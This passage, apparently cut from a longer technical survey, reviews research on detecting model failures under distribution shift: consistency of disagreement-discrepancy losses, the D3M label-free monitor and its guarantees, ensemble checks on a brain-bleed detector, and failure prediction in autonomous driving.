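Gradient descent cannot directly optimise a count of disagreements, so developers train critics with a smoother substitute loss. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that the losses of Ginsberg and colleagues and of Rosenfeld and Garg are inconsistent when there are more than two classes. This means that minimising either loss may not maximise the discrepancy, even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible critic.

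The problem arises for inputs that occur in both the old and the new data. Suppose there are ten classes, the network's answer is correct, and an input is half as common in the old data as in the new, after allowing for the weight on disagreement. The ideal critic contradicts the network here, because disagreeing gains more on the new data than it loses on the old. But the loss function used by Ginsberg and colleagues is lowest when the critic gives the network's answer a probability of one third and each of the other nine classes about 7.4%. The network's answer is still the most likely one, so the critic agrees with it.

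With $K$ classes, this happens when the ratio of old to new frequency is between $1/(K-1)$ and 1. For Rosenfeld and Garg's loss, the range is narrower, from $K/(2K-2)$ to 1. With ten classes, the lower bounds are 0.11 and 0.56. With two classes, both lower bounds are 1, so the ranges are empty and Detectron's results on Camelyon17, which has two classes, are unaffected.

If $q$ is the probability that the critic assigns to the network's answer, the replacement loss is $-\log(1-q)$. Marchant and colleagues present a proof that this loss is consistent for any number of classes. For the input above, it is also lowest at $q = 1/3$, but the critic can disagree by putting the remaining two thirds of the probability on a single class. The loss also permits spreading that probability evenly, so its practical value depends on how critics behave in experiments.

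Across 130 combinations of shift and model, the new loss gave the largest discrepancy in almost 80% of cases. This makes the error bound safer, because a critic that finds too small a discrepancy produces a bound that is too low. But with both the new loss and that of Rosenfeld and Garg, the bounds failed more often than the permitted rate $\delta$ when $\delta$ was small.

Marchant and colleagues also repeated the Detectron test on heart disease data with five levels of severity. The AUC for separating shifted windows from ordinary ones rose from 0.821 to 0.908 with 10 patients and from 0.913 to 0.984 with 20. With 50 patients, both versions were nearly perfect.

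### Monitoring without labels or stored training data

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a monitor that needs neither the training data nor further training once the network is in use. This matters because privacy rules may prevent a hospital from keeping training data with a deployed model, and a small device may not have room for it.

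D3M gives the network a Bayesian last layer, which returns a distribution of possible class scores for each input. To calibrate the alarm, the developer takes a random sample of held-out old inputs and draws many alternative sets of answers from these distributions. The monitor measures how often each set differs from the network's usual answers and keeps the highest rate. The developer repeats this many times and stores only these highest rates. In use, D3M computes the highest rate for a window of new inputs in the same way and raises the alarm if it exceeds, for example, 90% of the stored rates.

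All the variation comes from one layer, so the alternative answers would otherwise mostly agree. Nguyen and colleagues therefore draw each answer at random from the class probabilities, after adjusting how spread out they are. If the adjusted probability of the usual answer is 70%, the alternative differs from it 30% of the time. D3M's signal is partly the uncertainty of a single network, so it is less like a comparison of separate channels than the word "disagreement" suggests.

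With ten new inputs, D3M detected 40% of the shifts on CIFAR-10.1, 89% on Camelyon17 and 38% on the heart disease data. With 50, it detected 74%, 99% and 69% respectively. These figures are close to Detectron's, but the comparison favours D3M. Nguyen and colleagues allowed false alarms in up to 10% of windows, while their figures for Detectron match those Ginsberg and colleagues obtained with a 5% limit. The heart disease results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points at 50 inputs.

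#### What the guarantees cover

Nguyen and colleagues prove guarantees for an idealised, two-class version of D3M that can search every classifier with a low error rate on the old data. They assume the correct answer for a given input does not change. On harmless shifts, the false alarm rate exceeds the chosen level only by a term that shrinks exponentially as the training set grows. On harmful shifts, the monitor detects the change with high probability if it has enough new inputs and the highest disagreement rate is greater on new data than on old data.

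The number of new inputs needed is proportional to $1/(\xi - 2\epsilon_f)^2$, among other factors, where $\xi$ is the largest rise in disagreement that any of those classifiers shows and $\epsilon_f$ is the network's original error rate. If $\xi$ is 20 percentage points, reducing the original error rate from 5% to 2% cuts the number of inputs needed by a factor of about 2.6.

In these theorems, however, a shift counts as "harmful" if some classifier that does well on the old data disagrees with the network more often on the new data than on the old. The network may still be right. Nguyen and colleagues give a condition under which such a shift must also raise the error rate, but it requires disagreement to rise by at least twice the total variation distance between the old and new data. Disagreement can rise by at most that distance, which is the largest possible change in the probability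 of any event, so the condition can't be met in practice. The guarantee against false alarms therefore does not cover every shift that leaves accuracy intact.

The idealised monitor can also miss a harmful shift, however many inputs it receives. Suppose the network errs on 4% of old inputs. Another classifier with the same error rate could disagree with it on up to 8% of them, if the two never err together. If the highest disagreement rate on new data is 7%, the monitor registers a fall, even though the network's error rate may have risen from 4% to 7%. Nguyen and colleagues prove that in such cases the chance of detection is roughly no better than the false alarm rate. Training a more accurate network makes such misses less likely.

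D3M was also tested on hospital records, using a model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. A model trained on records from before 2018 lost little accuracy in later half-years, and D3M raised few alarms. When the model was trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and more and more patients of other ages were added, accuracy fell clearly. D3M and the competing methods all detected this shift, so disagreement offered no clear advantage there. But D3M raised fewer alarms than the other methods over the years when accuracy had fallen little.

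### Evidence from hospitals and driving

A study of brain scans gives detection and false alarm figures for an arrangement close to a redundant system. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, trained five networks of different designs to check a commercial detector of bleeding in the brain, which the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared. They ran all six on 2,919 scans:

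| | Detector right | Detector wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five networks agree with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagrees | 848 | 454 |

An alarm triggered by any disagreement would catch 454 of the detector's 592 errors (77%), but it would also go off for 848 of the detector's 2,327 correct answers (36%). The other 138 errors are silent failures, in which the networks all gave the same wrong answer despite their different architectures. Most of these involved very subtle bleeding or features that closely resembled it.

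Fang and colleagues propose a stricter rule with far fewer false alarms. It flags a positive answer if at most two of the five networks agree with it, and a negative answer only if none do. They calculated the results for three rates of bleeding among patients, close to the rates in their hospital's emergency, inpatient and outpatient departments. The gain in the table is the relative improvement in accuracy if radiologists correct every error the rule flags.

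| Patients with bleeding | Positive answers: gain, false alarms | Negative answers: gain, false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7%, 0.89% | 3.4%, 1.1% |
| 15% | 11%, 0.45% | 1.4%, 1.3% |
| 5% | 38%, 0.14% | 0.41%, 1.4% |

Checking negative answers is worthwhile in the emergency department but barely worthwhile among outpatients, where the detector rarely misses a case. A change in the mix of patients can therefore change how useful an alarm is, even if the networks and thresholds stay the same. Fang and colleagues did not test whether disagreement itself rises when scanners or patients change.

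Results from a driving simulator are more favourable. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) tested an ensemble of steering networks trained from different random initialisations. It used the variance of their outputs during normal driving to set an alarm threshold, then tested the alarm on more than 250 failures, some caused by conditions such as snow at night and others by faults planted in the network. The ensemble detected most failures without any false alarms, often several seconds in advance.

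The uncertainty methods in this study detected 6% to 15% more failures than two monitors that use no ensemble. One of these, SelfOracle, measures how poorly an autoencoder reconstructs the camera image, and the other examines which parts of the image the network attends to. SelfOracle may be a weak baseline in harder cases. It flagged only one or two of 15 unsafe plans in *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), which tested monitors on a different kind of driving model. Ensembles also suit steering angles better than class labels, because the copies' predicted angles can differ slightly before any copy makes a serious mistake.

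An acceptable false alarm rate is hard to reach on real driving data. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested monitors on recorded city driving, though these did not compare redundant channels. The study counted consecutive alarms as one event, because its windows overlap and one situation can trigger several. At one false alarm every two minutes, its monitor detected between 34% and 54% of the episodes in which a planned path led to a collision, depending on the planner. At one false alarm every 30 seconds, it detected 71% to 84%.

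The recordings contained only 50 minutes of driving, too little to measure a rate such as one false alarm per hour. If false alarms occur independently, a developer needs about three hours of driving without one to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per hour.
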